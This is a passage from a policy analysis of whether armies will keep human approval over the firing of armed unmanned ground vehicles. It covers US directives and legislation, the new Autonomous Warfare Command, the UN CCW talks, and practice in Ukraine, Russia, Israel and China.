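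The House committee's draft gives the Pentagon more freedom, mainly instructing it to update the directive. As Liang describes them, neither draft would require a person to approve each shot. In the summer it was still uncertain whether Congress would pass the Senate provisions, and it is unclear how far they had progressed by early December.

In late June, Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon had revised its doctrine on choosing targets. Life.ru, which receives Russian state funding, wrote in its headline that the Pentagon would entrust the choice to AI, but its summary mentions only a more important role for AI in future. That role could be anything from sorting images to selecting people to attack. This second-hand account is weak evidence that human approval is disappearing.

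No revised Directive 3000.09 appears to have become public by early December, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have finished the revision without publishing it. The 2023 text remains the best public guide to the rules, though it may no longer be in force.

On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of unmanned systems across the armed forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a four-star officer will lead it and that the services will create new career specialities for autonomous warfare. A later memo, described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), calls for nominating the commander by 7 January and reaching initial capability by 1 October 2027. The command needs legislation, but according to the memo,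 the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act in time.

The command doesn't change who may authorise a UGV to fire. It will give unmanned weapons a powerful advocate, and its approved mission is about speed, scale and cost, with no mention of human judgement. Still, specialists who spend a career with these machines may supervise them much better than soldiers who move on after a year.

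### How a rule can weaken without a rewrite

The Pentagon could also loosen human control by interpreting the existing directive broadly. A semi-autonomous weapon needs no senior review and may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical case in which drones are sent to attack a tank formation, but the formation breaks up before the drones arrive. It isn't clear whether the drones may then search the area for individual tanks.

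The same problem is worse with infantry. Suppose an operator selects a patrol of eight soldiers, the link fails, and the patrol scatters into a village. If the gun vehicle follows and shoots at anyone who looks like one of the eight, software is in effect choosing the targets. An army that called this semi-autonomous could avoid the senior review without changing the directive.

Some weapons can already attack without human approval. Just Security cites the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets by themselves. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to attack. If a UGV's software could do as much, its army might be able to remove human approval by changing a setting. An army that found its software unreliable would have a practical reason to keep human approval, but that reason would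 weaken as the software improved.

There can also be too few reviewers to do the job. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) describes an October audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress. In February, the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts, and in April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were unfinished. Officials who review an autonomous weapon must check that it is consistent with that plan.

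Hegseth's memo on drone defences shows another way to put pressure on reviewers. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials must record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". The memo isn't about armed UGVs, and quick approval makes sense when drones threaten a base. But if the Pentagon treated UGV reviews the same way, a reviewer with doubts about an armed UGV would have to explain delaying it, and might not have to explain approving it until it shot someone.

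### Two more years of talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts worked on possible elements of an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. According to a United Nations transcript, the group met formally for 30 days over the three years. In March 2026 its chair told Reuters that progress was urgently needed (Le Poidevin, 2026). By August more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate from the group's text, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026).

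The CCW's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts will instead draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide afterwards whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while JURIST reports that both Russia and the United States did. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons and raised procedural objections. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

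The conference's Swiss president called the result a "significant step forward", and it gives the experts a clearer task. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. If the expert group keeps its earlier pace, it will have 20 more days of formal meetings. Any protocol would bind only the states that accepted it, so the UN talks are unlikely this decade to force the United States or Russia to keep a person approving a UGV's shots. The talks could still influence other armies and the companies that want to sell to them.

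### Practice in Ukraine, Russia, Israel and China

Ukraine keeps its armed UGVs under strict human control but is giving its aerial drones more autonomy. In March 2026, people still made the UGVs' firing decisions. In Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 drone attack on Russian airfields, operators selected the targets on their screens, but the drones could continue after losing their radio signal, according to Just Security. The drones that reportedly killed soldiers near Bakhmut had more autonomy because software identified their targets.

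According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia's V2U aerial drone can find, choose and attack a target without an operator. Ukrainian intelligence has had reason to examine the drone closely, but it also has an interest in portraying Russian weapons as dangerous. Russian crews of ground vehicles went back to handheld consoles after losing Starlink, which suggests that their vehicles couldn't simply continue without an operator.

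Since the early 1990s, Israel has had an aerial drone, the Harpy, that detects and destroys enemy radars and arguably meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon. Recognising a radar by its signal is much easier than deciding whether a man beside a wall is surrendering. The Harpy is therefore good evidence that armies will accept autonomy against a narrow class of equipment, but weak evidence that they will accept it against people.

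**China** has supported a ban in the UN talks, but only on a narrow class of weapons whose features include being impossible to stop once started. A gun with a working stop button could fall outside such a ban. Reliable public information about how Chinese forces control their armed UGVs is too scarce for a comparison with Ukraine's practice.

There appears to be no reliable public report of an armed UGV selecting a target and firing without human approval. The better-known claims concern aircraft, and some are disputed. For example, a 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data link to their operators. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, but the manufacturer denied it.

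The lack of a confirmed case of a UGV firing without an operator's command is only moderate evidence that it hasn't happened. Video looks the same whether an operator or software fired the weapon, and an army has little reason to disclose which did. To find out, investigators would need the vehicle's records, its software or testimony from its crew.

### Which pressures are stronger

The costs of human control are easier for a commander to see than its benefits. Suppose a brigade loses two positions a month because its guns hold fire when jammed. If it let them fire alone, a serious friendly-fire incident would happen once every two years on average. Over a one-year tour, the commander would lose 24 positions under the first rule. Under the second, the commander would have about a 61% chance of seeing no incident at all:

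$$P(\text{no incident}) = e^{-1/2} \approx 0.61$$

Most commanders who tried the looser rule would therefore think it had worked, even if the rare incident did more harm than the lost positions. This is a good reason to leave the decision to someone who sees results from many brigades over several years.

A bad accident can quickly turn pressure to loosen human control into pressure to tighten it, as the Patriot shootdowns did. Allies can add to the pressure for restraint, since an American commander who loses the use of a base or road because an ally objects to armed UGVs may lose more than the vehicles were worth.

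Competition with rivals puts pressure on rules requiring human control. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that American policy has to take account of what adversaries are introducing, and that a new policy may be out of date within six months. If Russia fielded UGVs that kept fighting under jamming, Ukraine would have an immediate reason to copy them. The United States would have less reason to do so unless its own troops faced them. Regardless of the US directive, the first armies to stop requiring human approval for UGVs will therefore probably be those losing soldiers every day.

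The standard of "appropriate" human judgement will probably survive because it is flexible enough to permit very different weapons. The requirement that a human approve each shot will probably disappear first for guns that shoot down drones. Human approval before firing at people should last longer, but it is most at risk on a front line where signals are jammed, civilians have left and soldiers depend on the gun.

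### Events that would show which way the rules are going

| Event | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The revised directive exempts supervised guns that fire at people from senior review | The US is loosening control over armed UGVs |
| Congress writes the senior review and incident reporting into law | The American safeguards will be harder to remove |
| The Pentagon waives the review for an armed UGV, then renews the waiver | An emergency exception is becoming normal |
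| An army restricts its armed UGVs after a friendly-fire incident | Commanders' loss of trust outweighs the pressure for speed |
| The US or Russia accepts a binding CCW protocol that requires human approval to attack people | International rules may constrain a major military power |
| Investigators confirm that a UGV chose and shot a person without approval | Human approval has already given way on the ground |
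| An army sets its UGVs to keep choosing human targets after losing the link | Jamming has defeated the approval rule |

The lost-link setting is the most revealing of these, because it determines what the gun does when its operator loses contact, which is when keeping a person in control puts a military at the greatest disadvantage. Governments could publish it for each type of armed UGV without revealing radio frequencies or how the software recognises targets. They may still refuse, since an enemy who knew that a gun would hold its fire when jammed would have more reason to jam it.
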